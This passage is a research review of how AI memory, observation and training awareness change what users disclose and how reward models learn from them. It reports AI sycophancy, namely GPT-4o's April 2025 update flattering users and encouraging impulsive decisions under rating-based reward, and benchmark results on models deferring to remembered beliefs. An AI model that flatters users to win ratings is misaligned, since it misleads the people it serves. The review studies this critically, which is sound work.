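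In one experiment, with 2,321 people, some participants wrote down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm could be wrong. They then ranked analytical attributes no higher than people facing a human assessor did. In the other, with 2,370 people, some participants read that it was a misjudgment to think that an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition. They ranked analytical attributes lower than people facing a human assessor did. They may have taken the message as a hint about the right answer, so the first experiment is more convincing. In both experiments, the intervention changed how people described themselves, although the supposed assessor stayed the same.

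In a last experiment, an AI handled the early stages and a person made the final decision, which resembles how many employers use AI. People's self-descriptions fell between those for an AI alone and those for a human alone. Promising people that a human will make the final decision therefore seems to weaken the effect without removing it.

Applicants who thought an AI was assessing them also reported putting less weight on ethical and social considerations, whereas people in the ultimatum game became stricter about fairness when they thought an AI was learning from them. This contrast comes from an exploratory analysis of very different tasks, but it makes sense, because people teaching an AI pass on what they think it should value, while applicants show it what they think it already values. Predicting how awareness of an AI will change people's behaviour therefore requires knowing whether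 they think they are teaching it or being assessed by it.

An assistant with memory could lead a user to correct its answers so that it learns his preferences, and also to describe his problems in the way he thinks suits a machine. A man who gets breathless, for example, might tell it how many stairs he can climb but not that he is frightened. However, the sessions in these studies were short, and no AI brought up anything participants had said in an earlier conversation. The applicants also had a reason to please the assessor that most users of a personal assistant don't have.

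### Does teaching spoil the data?

Deliberate teaching can be called a distortion because a company that collects people's choices to learn how they normally behave will get the wrong answer if the collection itself changes what they choose. Cen and colleagues add that the error depends on the system, since people who think it tracks likes will produce different data from people who think it tracks time. Data from one algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to how the same people would behave under another.

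But a wrong prediction of behaviour can still lead to the outcome people wanted. Suppose that 70% of people would normally accept $3 out of $10 and 80% would accept $4. An AI built to keep as much money as possible would offer $3, because it would keep 0.7 × $7 = $4.90 on average, compared with 0.8 × $6 = $4.80. Now suppose that people who know they are training it accept $3 only half the time. The AI's estimate of what it would keep by offering $3 falls to $3.50, so it offers $4 instead. When it later meets people who aren't trying to teach it, it earns ten cents less per round on average, and they receive $3.20 instead of $2.10.

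The data were misleading for anyone who wanted the AI to bargain hard, but the people who supplied the data got a fairer AI. Whether this counts as corruption depends on whose purpose the AI is supposed to serve.

The choices people make when training an AI are also arguably better evidence of what they value. Someone who accepts $2 may want the money without thinking the split is right. When he trains an AI for strangers, he has a reason to consider how they should be treated. For an AI that will divide money between other people, his view on that is more useful than the lowest amount he would take himself. Similarly, a listener who skips a song he enjoys shows what he wants to hear next month, even though the skip misrepresents his opinion of the song.

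The weak point in this argument is that people may not have considered the question. If Kool is right that some participants followed their natural tendencies, the reminder about training prompted a reflex, and the resulting choices don't deserve extra weight as considered judgements. The 2025 experiments also show how a fair-minded reflex could backfire. An AI that learns to reject low offers might turn down $3 on behalf of someone who badly needs the money and would gladly have taken it.

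What an AI learns also depends on who teaches it. Lauren Treiman, who led the ultimatum game studies, welcomed the participants' wish for fairness but told Washington University in St. Louis that "other people might have different agendas". In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to write racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Even well-meaning people can disagree about what to teach an AI. Some think a donated kidney should go to whoever has waited longest, others to the youngest or the most urgent patient, and an AI that learned from all of them would need some way to resolve the disagreement.

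*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a working platform, which ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what users did, the recommendation algorithm learned from the change, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. This shows that a learning system can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting change in what people see, though it isn't evidence of deliberate teaching, because the users weren't trying to teach the system anything. The researchers also suggest that platforms could use carefully designed campaigns to discover preferences that ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal, which supports the more favourable view of altered data.

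Training on people's responses is harder to justify when only some of them are trying to teach the AI than when all of them are. In *Opting In?*, a rejection from someone who had read about the training could have been an attempt to teach the AI, while the same rejection from someone who hadn't was probably just a response to the offer. A reward model trained on both would not distinguish between them. Developers could help separate the two by asking different questions, such as whether an answer was useful and whether the user wants more like it. In the ultimatum game, they could ask what a person would accept and what an AI should offer. This would help only when users are willing to say what they want.

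## Studies of people who use assistants that remember

People tell assistants about debts, illnesses and failing marriages, whereas the ultimatum game revealed only whether people would accept $3, and the music player only which songs they liked. The most direct evidence on memory therefore comes from studies in which people confide in a chatbot that may remember what they said. A few are experiments, which are the best guide to whether memory changes what people say. Most of the others are interviews, which better show how people hold back.

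### A stranger and a companion

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, recruited 127 Americans for two short chats about a day apart. Of these, 64 talked to a "Familiar" chatbot, which introduced itself as a companion that would remember what they shared. In the second chat, it displayed the first conversation above the new one. The other 63 talked to a "Stranger" chatbot, which told them each time that it didn't know them and wouldn't remember the conversation.

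Everyone answered the same questions in two chats. One chat was emotional, about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other was factual, about things like music and cooking. The researchers randomised the order. After each chat, participants rated how comfortable they had felt disclosing things, from 1 to 7.

| Chat | Stranger | Familiar | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional, on the first day | 5.92 | 5.20 | Yes |
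| Emotional, on the second day | 6.04 | 5.87 | No |
| Factual, on the first day | 5.66 | 5.88 | No |
| Factual, on the second day | 6.11 | 5.69 | No |

People were more comfortable discussing emotional subjects with the chatbot that promised to forget, mainly when they had to discuss loneliness at the first meeting. The promise made no clear difference on factual subjects. The preference partly reversed among people who started with hobbies, who enjoyed the emotional chat more with the Familiar chatbot (5.70 out of 7, compared with 4.77) and were keener to continue using it on both days. One of them said starting with safe topics had made it easier to open up later.

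The evidence that the order matters is weak. The gap in comfort was 0.72 points on the first day and 0.17 on the second, but with only about 32 people in each group, that change could easily be chance. The results do fit the idea that memory builds rapport once people have had time to warm up.

Feeling comfortable with a chatbot also doesn't necessarily mean disclosing more to it. Cox and colleagues counted participants' words but didn't read what they had written. In the emotional chats, people wrote an average of 86 words to the Stranger chatbot and 73 to the Familiar one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two groups rated their own honesty about equally, although one person who talked to the Familiar chatbot admitted keeping some answers about relationships vague.

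The chatbots also differed in ways other than memory. The Stranger told people that forgetting would help it stay free of judgement. That reassurance alone could have put them at ease. There was no third chatbot that left memory out of its introduction, so it is unclear whether the promise to forget relaxed people or the promise to remember made them tense.

People seem to react similarly when they share things with one another. Hofstetter, Rüppell and John found in *Temporary Sharing Prompts Unrestrained Disclosures That Leave Lasting Negative Impressions* (2017) that people took less inhibited selfies when they expected the pictures to disappear. Viewers thought worse of the people in these selfies, and that impression outlasted the pictures. A promise to delete what people share can therefore encourage them to share things that still count against them. Cox and colleagues also cite a study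 in which people revealed more in Instagram Stories, which disappear. But those users also felt that a closer circle was watching, so the time limit may not have been the only reason.

### Five days of relationship advice

The largest experiment on memory is Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), which had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. It randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that kept nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a questionnaire everyone completed beforehand. The analysis covers 992 people.

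Participants reported deeper and more intimate conversations as the week went on, whether or not the chatbot remembered them. Memory made no detectable difference to how much they regretted sharing or how creepy they found the chatbot.

The conversation logs gave a slightly different result. The average count of personal disclosures was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The count also rose faster with memory. The fitted trend implies a gap of about 0.1 disclosures on the first day, when the chatbot had nothing to remember, and about 0.5 on the last. People may therefore disclose more when a chatbot remembers them, without noticing that they do. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory and didn't correct it for the number of outcomes they examined, so another study needs to confirm the results.

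If the effect is real, it is the opposite of a chilling effect, but this trial was unlikely to detect a chilling effect. Participants had signed up for repeated sessions and talked about subjects the researchers had chosen. They had first spent about 26 minutes answering questions about their lives, and the researchers didn't invite back anyone who left exceptionally many blank. That rule was meant to remove careless participants, but it could also have removed some very guarded ones.

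The researchers also didn't tell participants which chatbot they had used until the end. Participants could tell that the chatbot knew things about them, but none had to decide whether to mention something sensitive, such as an affair, after reading that an assistant would keep the information. The trial is therefore better evidence about how memory affects rapport than about whether fear of being remembered makes people hold back.

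On the first day, before the chatbot had any memories, people in the memory group were already less inclined to take its advice. The researchers suspect that this came from extra instructions telling that group's chatbot how to personalise its answers. Those instructions might also explain some later differences, but they can't easily explain a gap in disclosure that grew from day to day.

An earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, found that access to past chats made people see an AI more as a friend than a tool, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

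### Why a remembering chatbot might hear more

*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) tested how a chatbot's memory affects what users disclose, using simulated users played by language models. Memory had an effect only after the chatbot had replied using details from earlier sessions. When the researchers deleted those details from a single reply, most of that reply's effect on the user's next message disappeared. This mechanism is plausible, but simulated users don't risk losing a job or having a spouse read their chats, so the study can't show how fear would interfere.

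A chatbot's memory can also steer people towards particular subjects without making them more open in general. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for managing stress, compared an ordinary version with one that remembered physiological data from a wearable device and brought it into the conversation. People who used the version with memory wrote more about their bodies, by 0.56 standard deviations, but did not use significantly more words for distress or emotion. Both groups wanted the chatbot to remember more of their conversations, which is some evidence that people value memory even when discussing stress.

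In *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure with Large Language Model-Driven Chatbots for Public Health Intervention*, Jo and colleagues (2024) examined call logs from real use of a public-health chatbot that remembered people between calls. They found that memory was associated with more disclosure about health. According to Cox and colleagues' summary of the study, memory also made the chatbot feel more familiar but raised privacy concerns.

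Call logs are more useful than ratings of comfort in one respect, because they record what people said. But a chatbot that remembers a bad knee is likely to ask about it, and anyone who answers will appear to disclose more. People who take calls from a health service also expect questions about their health, so they may react differently from someone whose recipe assistant asks about their breathing.

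Together, these studies provide more evidence of rapport than of fear once a conversation is under way. They provide much less evidence about whether people start a conversation at all, because the researchers arranged the conversations in every experiment.

### Which controls reassure people

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans who already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month to imagine choosing one for that purpose. Each person read about four of nine privacy controls and rated how much each control would change their willingness to use the chatbot.

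The odds ratios in the table compare each control with a button for deleting conversations. A ratio below 1 means people tended to rate the control lower than the delete button.

| Control | Willingness to use the chatbot | Feeling of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.11 (not significant) |
| Anonymous chat, which leaves no history | 0.71 (not significant) | 0.62 |
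| Switch for turning memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Opt-out from model training | 0.31 | 0.25 |

These figures mean that a memory switch reassures people less than a delete button does. They don't mean that the switch puts people off, although the researchers sometimes describe the results that way. One participant explained that turning memory off would keep secrets safe but also prevent a relationship with the chatbot from developing. With deletion, a user can have the conversation first and then decide whether to keep it.

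Fifty participants liked anonymous chats because they wouldn't come across their old distress again, and one dreaded building up a "cringe archive". This reason to avoid memory has nothing to do with companies, employers or governments, so no promise about who can access the data would remove it.

Among people who rated the delete button, 46% said they had already used one to remove emotionally sensitive conversations. Only 14% of those who rated the training opt-out had used one. Some people didn't understand what training meant, and others had never considered that a company might train on their chats until they read about the opt-out.

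About 17% of participants doubted that any control could protect them. They have some grounds for this, since Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested five assistants and found traces of personal information in all of them after deletion.

### How people keep things out of memory

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Interviews give a better idea of how people act on that view.

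Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory. Many kept certain subjects private but shared freely about others. One was happy for the assistant to remember coding formats and textbook points, but not bank cards or ID numbers. Others withheld their home address, their political views or unpublished research. One removed identifying details from text before entering it, and rejected memory altogether because they wanted the assistant to treat every task separately.

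Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners, on services such as Replika and Character.AI. Several worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much data. They saw the shared history as part of the relationship, so losing it would mean losing some of the companion they knew.

Even so, four of the 15 participants used fake names, four held back photos, and one signed up with an alternate email address. Some deleted conversations from the companion's memory to control what information it had about them. Participants often trusted the companion but distrusted the company behind it. One was more careful with ChatGPT than with a companion, perhaps partly because the companion felt more like a person.

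For *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), Guo, He and Quan interviewed 14 people about AI companions and other characters. One had started a new conversation to keep an old personal problem out of an unrelated task, and objected when the problem came up anyway. The same person was annoyed at having to repeat instructions, so wanting less memory in one situation doesn't mean wanting less everywhere. Similarly, some of the 20 participants in *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of software development with ChatGPT, welcomed it remembering a project but were less comfortable with it remembering personal details. Some said they might become more selective about what they shared.

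Many people misunderstand what an assistant keeps, which limits the tactics they can use. Two of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees thought memory ended with each conversation, while others thought it was used to train the model. In *Biased or Personalized?*, 15 participants knew that information could carry over between chats, but only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that Malki and colleagues surveyed UK users and found little use of privacy controls and many wrong expectations about deletion and training opt-outs.

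Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users about its memory. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) review research on the subject in *What should AI forget?* and write that users find AI memory too detailed and are often surprised by what it has kept. That surprise makes sense, since ChatGPT created nearly all the entries in Dash and colleagues' audit without being asked. It also means many people become careful only after they have shared something.

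### Discretion and self-censorship

Someone who never types a bank card number into a chatbot is using ordinary discretion and still gets the same recipe or travel plan. Withholding information becomes self-censorship that matters when the person gets a worse answer or never asks the question.

| Tactic | Example | Likely cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Private zones | Leaving out bank details or unpublished research | None for bank details, but no help with the research |
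| Rewording | Removing names, or staying vague about a relationship | Little for names, but vaguer advice about the relationship |
| False details or a separate account | Using a fake name or another email address | Usually little |
| Deletion | Removing a conversation after getting an answer | The loss of a useful record |
| New or temporary chat | Keeping an old problem out of a new task | Having to repeat background information |
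| Refusal | Avoiding memory altogether | Less personal help |

Withholding or falsifying personal details can be harmless or harmful, depending on the detail. A man who asks about getting breathless on the stairs will get just as good an answer if he gives a false name, but he may get dangerous reassurance if he leaves out his age or says the problem started yesterday.

Many people share sensitive things anyway because they need help. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 Americans who had told an assistant something and later wanted it to forget. Some had asked for legal guidance or sexual health information, which an assistant can't give properly without the details. Others had said more than they intended while upset, drunk or short of sleep. Temporary chats don't help much in these cases, because the user has to choose one before the conversation starts.

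What people are willing to let an assistant remember also depends on context. One example in the study is a person who doesn't mind an assistant remembering that they work in technology, but doesn't want it to remember that they are looking for another job. Someone in that position may stop using a work account to get help with their CV. This matters little if they switch to a personal account, but otherwise they lose the help.

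None of these studies measured whether people get worse answers when they hold back information. Researchers could test this by asking volunteers to write a question twice, first as they would put it to an assistant that remembers, and then with everything they would tell one that forgets. Experts could compare the answers to both versions without knowing which was which. If the answers were equally good, most of the caution would be harmless.

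### Why interviews can't give rates

Four of Chiu and Foote's 15 interviewees (27%) used fake names, but the sample is too small and selective to show how common this is among companion users. Even if the 15 had been chosen at random, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 8% and 55%. Chiu and Foote recruited partly from a Reddit forum for Replika fans and looked mainly for people who had confided in a companion. Xu and colleagues accepted only people who had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so they decline to treat their counts as estimates of how common each concern is.

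Interviews also miss things people don't think to mention. Someone who never mentions temporary chats may use them every week. Talking about privacy can itself make people more careful. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said taking part and using a privacy panel had made them think more about privacy or become more cautious. One had begun removing or faking personal data before sending prompts.

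Studies of current users also leave out people who stopped using assistants because of memory. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant, 20 leave because they dislike being remembered, and 10 of the remaining 80 hold back information. A survey of current users would find that 12.5% had changed their behaviour, although 30% of the original 100 had. Kwesi and colleagues acknowledge that their study excluded non-users and people who actively avoid these chatbots. To count people who quit, researchers would have to survey the general population or follow new users from the start, including those who leave.

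### The missing on/off trial

Nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison of memory switched on and off in an assistant that people already use for their own purposes. The DeepMind trial comes closest, but its participants discussed set topics with a research chatbot. Companies may have run such comparisons privately.

A company could run a randomized trial by randomly choosing whether memory starts on or off for new users, while leaving everyone free to change the setting. For at least six months, it would record how many people in each group asked about sensitive subjects, used temporary chats, deleted conversations or stopped using the assistant. It would have to analyze everyone in their original group, because dropping people who switched memory off or left would exclude many of those whose caution it wanted to measure.

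The trial should also separate the effect of memory from the effect of knowing about it. Within each group, half the users could get a prominent, truthful notice about their setting, while the other half got only the usual settings page. If memory builds rapport, people with memory on would gradually disclose more, even without the notice. If memory causes fear, those who also got the notice would ask fewer sensitive questions, and if they then got used to being remembered, that drop would fade after a few weeks.

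Logs from one assistant can't show whether a person who stopped asking it about a topic, such as an illness, asked a search engine instead. Researchers could check this if some volunteers shared their search and browsing histories. They would also need short surveys, because someone with memory off may still believe that the assistant remembers everything.

The trial would need to be large. Suppose 30% of people without memory ask about a sensitive health matter in a given month, and memory lowers this to 27%, a change similar in size to those in the experiments with reminders. Researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Together, the two groups would be about seven times the size of the DeepMind trial. Recruiting that many people would be difficult for a university but easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

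## What user data reaches training, and how memory alters feedback

People who hold back from an assistant can skew the models that others use only if companies train on what users type and click, which they usually do with personal accounts. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared the policies, settings and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and concluded that every major provider trains on consumer chats by default. DeepSeek is the least certain case because its policy allows training but doesn't specify what happens if a user never changes a setting.

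Christakis also cites a 2025 study by Jennifer King and colleagues that found the same default at six American developers, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Press reports from September 2026 describe similar practices. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, and *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed Copilot and Meta AI among the tools that collect chats to improve their responses.

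### Opting out, and what a thumbs-down can undo

The table combines Christakis's comparison with the companies' own help pages.

| Assistant | How to opt out of training | What the user loses | What rating an answer can still release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Nothing | The whole conversation |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep activity" | Saved chats and, outside Europe, some personalisation | The last 24 hours of chats |
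| Claude | Turn off "Help Improve Claude" | No features | Apparently the whole conversation |
| Grok | Change the privacy settings on X or grok.com | Nothing stated | The whole conversation |
| DeepSeek | The policy grants a right to opt out but gives no clear route | Unclear | Unclear |

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if someone who has opted out of training rates an answer in it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar use of ratings and makes no exception for people who have opted out. When a user gives feedback, Google collects up to a day of earlier chats as context. If a man with "Keep activity" turned off asks about his breathing in the morning and gives a recipe a thumbs-down in the evening, Google could therefore receive both conversations.

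According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*, opting out keeps a user's chats out of later training runs but doesn't remove them from models already trained or from training that has already begun. Google's settings also don't stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Temporary chats are the simplest way to keep a single conversation out of training. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all have a version, and their developers state that they don't train on these chats.

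Business accounts also mostly stay out of training. OpenAI excludes them by default, and Anthropic trains on commercial customers' chats only if they send feedback or give permission. An employee who rates an answer in Claude could therefore let Anthropic train on a conversation he wrote with his manager in mind.

### Which records shape a model

OpenAI says ChatGPT improves by further training on full conversations, but doesn't say how. Christakis notes that companies use "improve" to mean several things, including training future models, building safety filters and analysing how people use a product. If developers take only the questions from users' chats, self-censorship changes which subjects a model is trained on. If they also treat users' replies as a sign that an answer worked, self-censorship also changes which answers count as good in training.

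Paid raters supply another kind of data. Google has reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve later answers. These reviewers have no private reason to censor the question, because somebody else asked it, but an employer or contractor can observe them. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content by authorised staff, apparently mainly for security. If raters also expect someone to score their judgements, they may choose the answer the guidelines favour over the one they think is better. Monitoring could also make them more careful, as it seems to have done for call-centre staff. The companies publish too little about how they check raters to show which effect is stronger.

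OpenAI has been most open about thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses them to teach its models how to apply its principles. It also uses them in A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries a new model before its release. OpenAI compares these users' ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns. Usage therefore influences which models OpenAI releases, but the company hasn't said whether it also rewards a model during training for keeping people in the app.

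Outsiders also don't know how many people opt out, how companies choose chats for training or how much weight they give each kind of feedback. Without this information, outsiders can't calculate how much changes in people's behaviour have already affected a model.

### What privacy protection removes from the data

Some companies ask users to limit what they share. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* quotes an on-screen notice telling people with saved chats, "don't enter info that you wouldn't want reviewed or used." OpenAI gives nearly the same advice on a help page. Users who follow this advice keep sensitive details out of the chats that these companies train on.

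Temporary chats remove less data from training than account-wide opt-outs, but the data they remove is more likely to be sensitive. Someone who opts out removes recipes and spreadsheet formulas along with questions about debt, while someone who leaves training on and opens a temporary chat for the debt questions removes only those. Judging by the training data, he cooks and uses spreadsheets but has no money problems. If many people do this, a company could collect millions of chats that include few of the questions people find hardest to ask.

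Companies remove some of this information themselves. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says in its *Claude data privacy FAQ* that it filters or obscures sensitive data. These steps protect people who shared more than they meant to. They may also make a frank question about breathlessness vaguer by removing details that affect the right answer. Neither company explains exactly what it removes.

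Anthropic may still use an opted-out user's conversations if its safety classifiers, which are models that detect harmful content, flag them. It can use these conversations to train its safety models. The training data for those models could then include the user's conversations that looked dangerous but none of their harmless questions on the same subjects.

The gaps are probably moderate now, because many people keep the default settings and share sensitive things anyway. Companies can also pay doctors or lawyers to write difficult questions, though an expert may not know how a frightened person would phrase one.

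The gaps could grow if companies asked for permission more often. Christakis cites a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, published in 2024, in which fewer than 29% accepted the use of health information to train chatbots. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training, no advertising and as little human review as possible. If it became popular, developers would lose many of their most useful examples. But Christakis also argues that uncertainty about confidentiality makes people withhold details. If he is right, some of those details already don't reach training, and a sealed mode would at least help users get better answers.

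### The same question, a more flattering answer

Memory can also distort feedback even if users don't change their behavior, because it changes the answers they rate. The main concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile, much as a commercial assistant might.

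The researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by readers. They rewrote the posts as general requests for advice and gave them to five models, with and without a student's history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Because the questions stayed the same, any change in the answers had to come from the models.

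| Model | Sycophantic answers with no history | Change with a memory profile | Change with the full conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | Not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised, so the models can't have been reacting only to information about the students. Jain and colleagues suspect the larger effect came from the instructions accompanying the profile, which told the model to personalise its answer. Three of the models also became 5 to 15 points more sycophantic after reading unrelated conversations that contained no personal information.

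How well a model understood a student's personality made no detectable difference to how much it flattered the student, at least in the two models where the researchers measured this. Users who reveal little about themselves might therefore get as much flattery as those who reveal a lot.

Political explanations followed a different pattern. The students rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Giving the model their conversations made no significant difference on average. But the match was a quarter to half a point closer when the model could infer their politics very accurately than when it could not infer them at all. People who keep their politics out of their chats may therefore get explanations less slanted towards their views.

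The researchers built the user profiles themselves, so the study can't show how often ChatGPT's or Gemini's own memory has this effect. A language model judged the advice, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Still, a 45-point change is too large to dismiss as noise from the judge, and the result for GPT 5.1 suggests that developers can avoid the problem.

### A benchmark built from hard cases

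*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a larger set of memories and questions. In 200 cases, it tested whether the model deferred to a remembered belief or trait that should not have affected the answer. Another 200 cases tested for leakage, in which a memory affects an answer on an unrelated subject. A model failed a case if any of three attempts went wrong.

That rule produced median failure rates of 97.8% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. Users normally get one answer, so single-attempt results are more informative.

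| Model | Sycophancy, one attempt | Sycophancy, any of three | Leakage, one attempt | Leakage, any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 59% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76% | 87.5% | 6.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.5% | 100% | 33.5% | 59.5% |
| Grok 4 | 99% | 100% | 55% | 86% |
| Median of all 18 | 87% | 98% | 28% | 53% |

Even the single-attempt figures don't measure how often assistants fail in everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably caused failures, then kept the most effective ones. They argue that the sycophancy cases come close to the risk in real use. Each case may be realistic, but a set chosen this way can't show how common such cases are.

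The benchmark gives better evidence that memory causes the failures. When the researchers removed the memories in tests of five models, the average sycophancy failure rate fell to about 30%. The true rate without memory may be even lower, because the judge could see the memories and may have mistaken coincidental agreement with them for deference.

Removing memories also has a downside. The researchers tried giving models only memories worded similarly enough to the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% and leakage from 50% to zero, but failures rose from 20% to 97% when memory should have helped. A company that judged this filter only by its effect on sycophancy would miss that it made memory nearly useless.

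### What happened to ChatGPT in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed that user ratings can make a widely used model behave worse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

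OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of changes, including better use of memory and a new reward signal (a score used in training) based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

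OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and released the update.

Nothing in this account suggests that users were hiding anything or trying to teach the system. Honest ratings can still skew a model's training if people reward answers for making them feel good. Any error from self-censorship would be additional, so a company would have to correct for the error from feel-good ratings even if it got everyone to behave naturally.

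OpenAI was more cautious about memory, saying it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. This is compatible with the academic results. Jain and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user was at fault, and Pulipaka and colleagues searched for failures, whereas most ordinary questions give a model less opportunity to flatter. OpenAI's lack of evidence is also only weak evidence against a broad increase, because its release process had no sycophancy test at the time. The company promised to add one and to give more weight to experts' concerns.

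The company's explanation is credible, partly because it is embarrassing, but the company didn't publish an experiment showing how much the ratings, the memory changes and the rest of the update each contributed.

### Three reasons for a higher rating

Suppose a company finds that people click thumbs-up more often when memory is on. The answers may be better because the assistant knows about an allergy or an unfinished project, or they may be more flattering. Users may also be asking safer questions because they know the assistant will remember them.

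The answer to a safer question can easily get a higher rating. If the man who gets breathless asks what causes breathlessness in middle age, he may get a clear list and click thumbs-up. If he describes his own symptoms, the assistant may tell him to see a doctor this week. That advice is more useful to him, but he could rate it lower because he doesn't want to hear it.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to randomly assign people to have memory on or off. They would then generate two answers to each question from the memory-on group, one with the memories and one without, and ask the person who asked it to rate both without knowing which was which.

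Imagine that 80% of answers get a thumbs-up in the group with memory and 70% in the group without it. If the first group's questions get 74% when the assistant ignores the memories, the 10-point gap divides like this:

80 − 70 = (80 − 74) + (74 − 70) = 6 + 4

Six points come from memory's effect on the answers, because the questions were the same. The other four come from differences in what people asked or how they rated the answers. Researchers could check whether people were guarded by having independent judges compare how much personal detail the two groups included in their questions.

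The six points could still reflect either better help or more flattery. Distinguishing them would require experts who know the user's real circumstances to judge both answers without knowing which one used memory. If the experts also prefer the answers that use memory, those answers are probably better, but if only the users prefer them, flattery is the likelier explanation. The experts need to know the circumstances because an answer can look excellent for the question as typed and still be wrong for the user, for example if he left out his chest pain.

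OpenAI already asks some users to choose between side-by-side answers, so it would need little new infrastructure to run the part of this test that holds the question constant. An ordinary A/B test of memory would show only the 10-point gap, and a company could easily misattribute the whole gap to better answers.

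## How changed behaviour distorts learned preferences

A reward model learns from people's choices, so the harm from users being guarded depends on how their caution changes what they choose. The same amount of caution can leave a learned preference unchanged, weaken it or reverse it.

### A penalty on the franker answer

The formula given earlier for predicting a choice from two scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In short form it is

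*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

Imagine that the man who gets breathless on the stairs has to choose between two answers. Answer A asks him bluntly about his smoking and his weight, while answer B lists common causes. He finds A more useful, but choosing it would leave a record suggesting that its questions apply to him. Let δ, the observation penalty, be the amount this takes off A's appeal:

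*P*(A chosen) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B) − δ)

If 70% of people like him would choose A in private, the true gap between the scores is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The table shows what a developer would see at different penalties.

| Observation penalty (δ) | Gap that remains | Share choosing the franker answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.14 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 1 | −0.15 | 46% |

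With a penalty of 1, the reward model would rank the general list above the blunt answer, although most people prefer the blunt one. Any penalty above 0.85 would have this effect.

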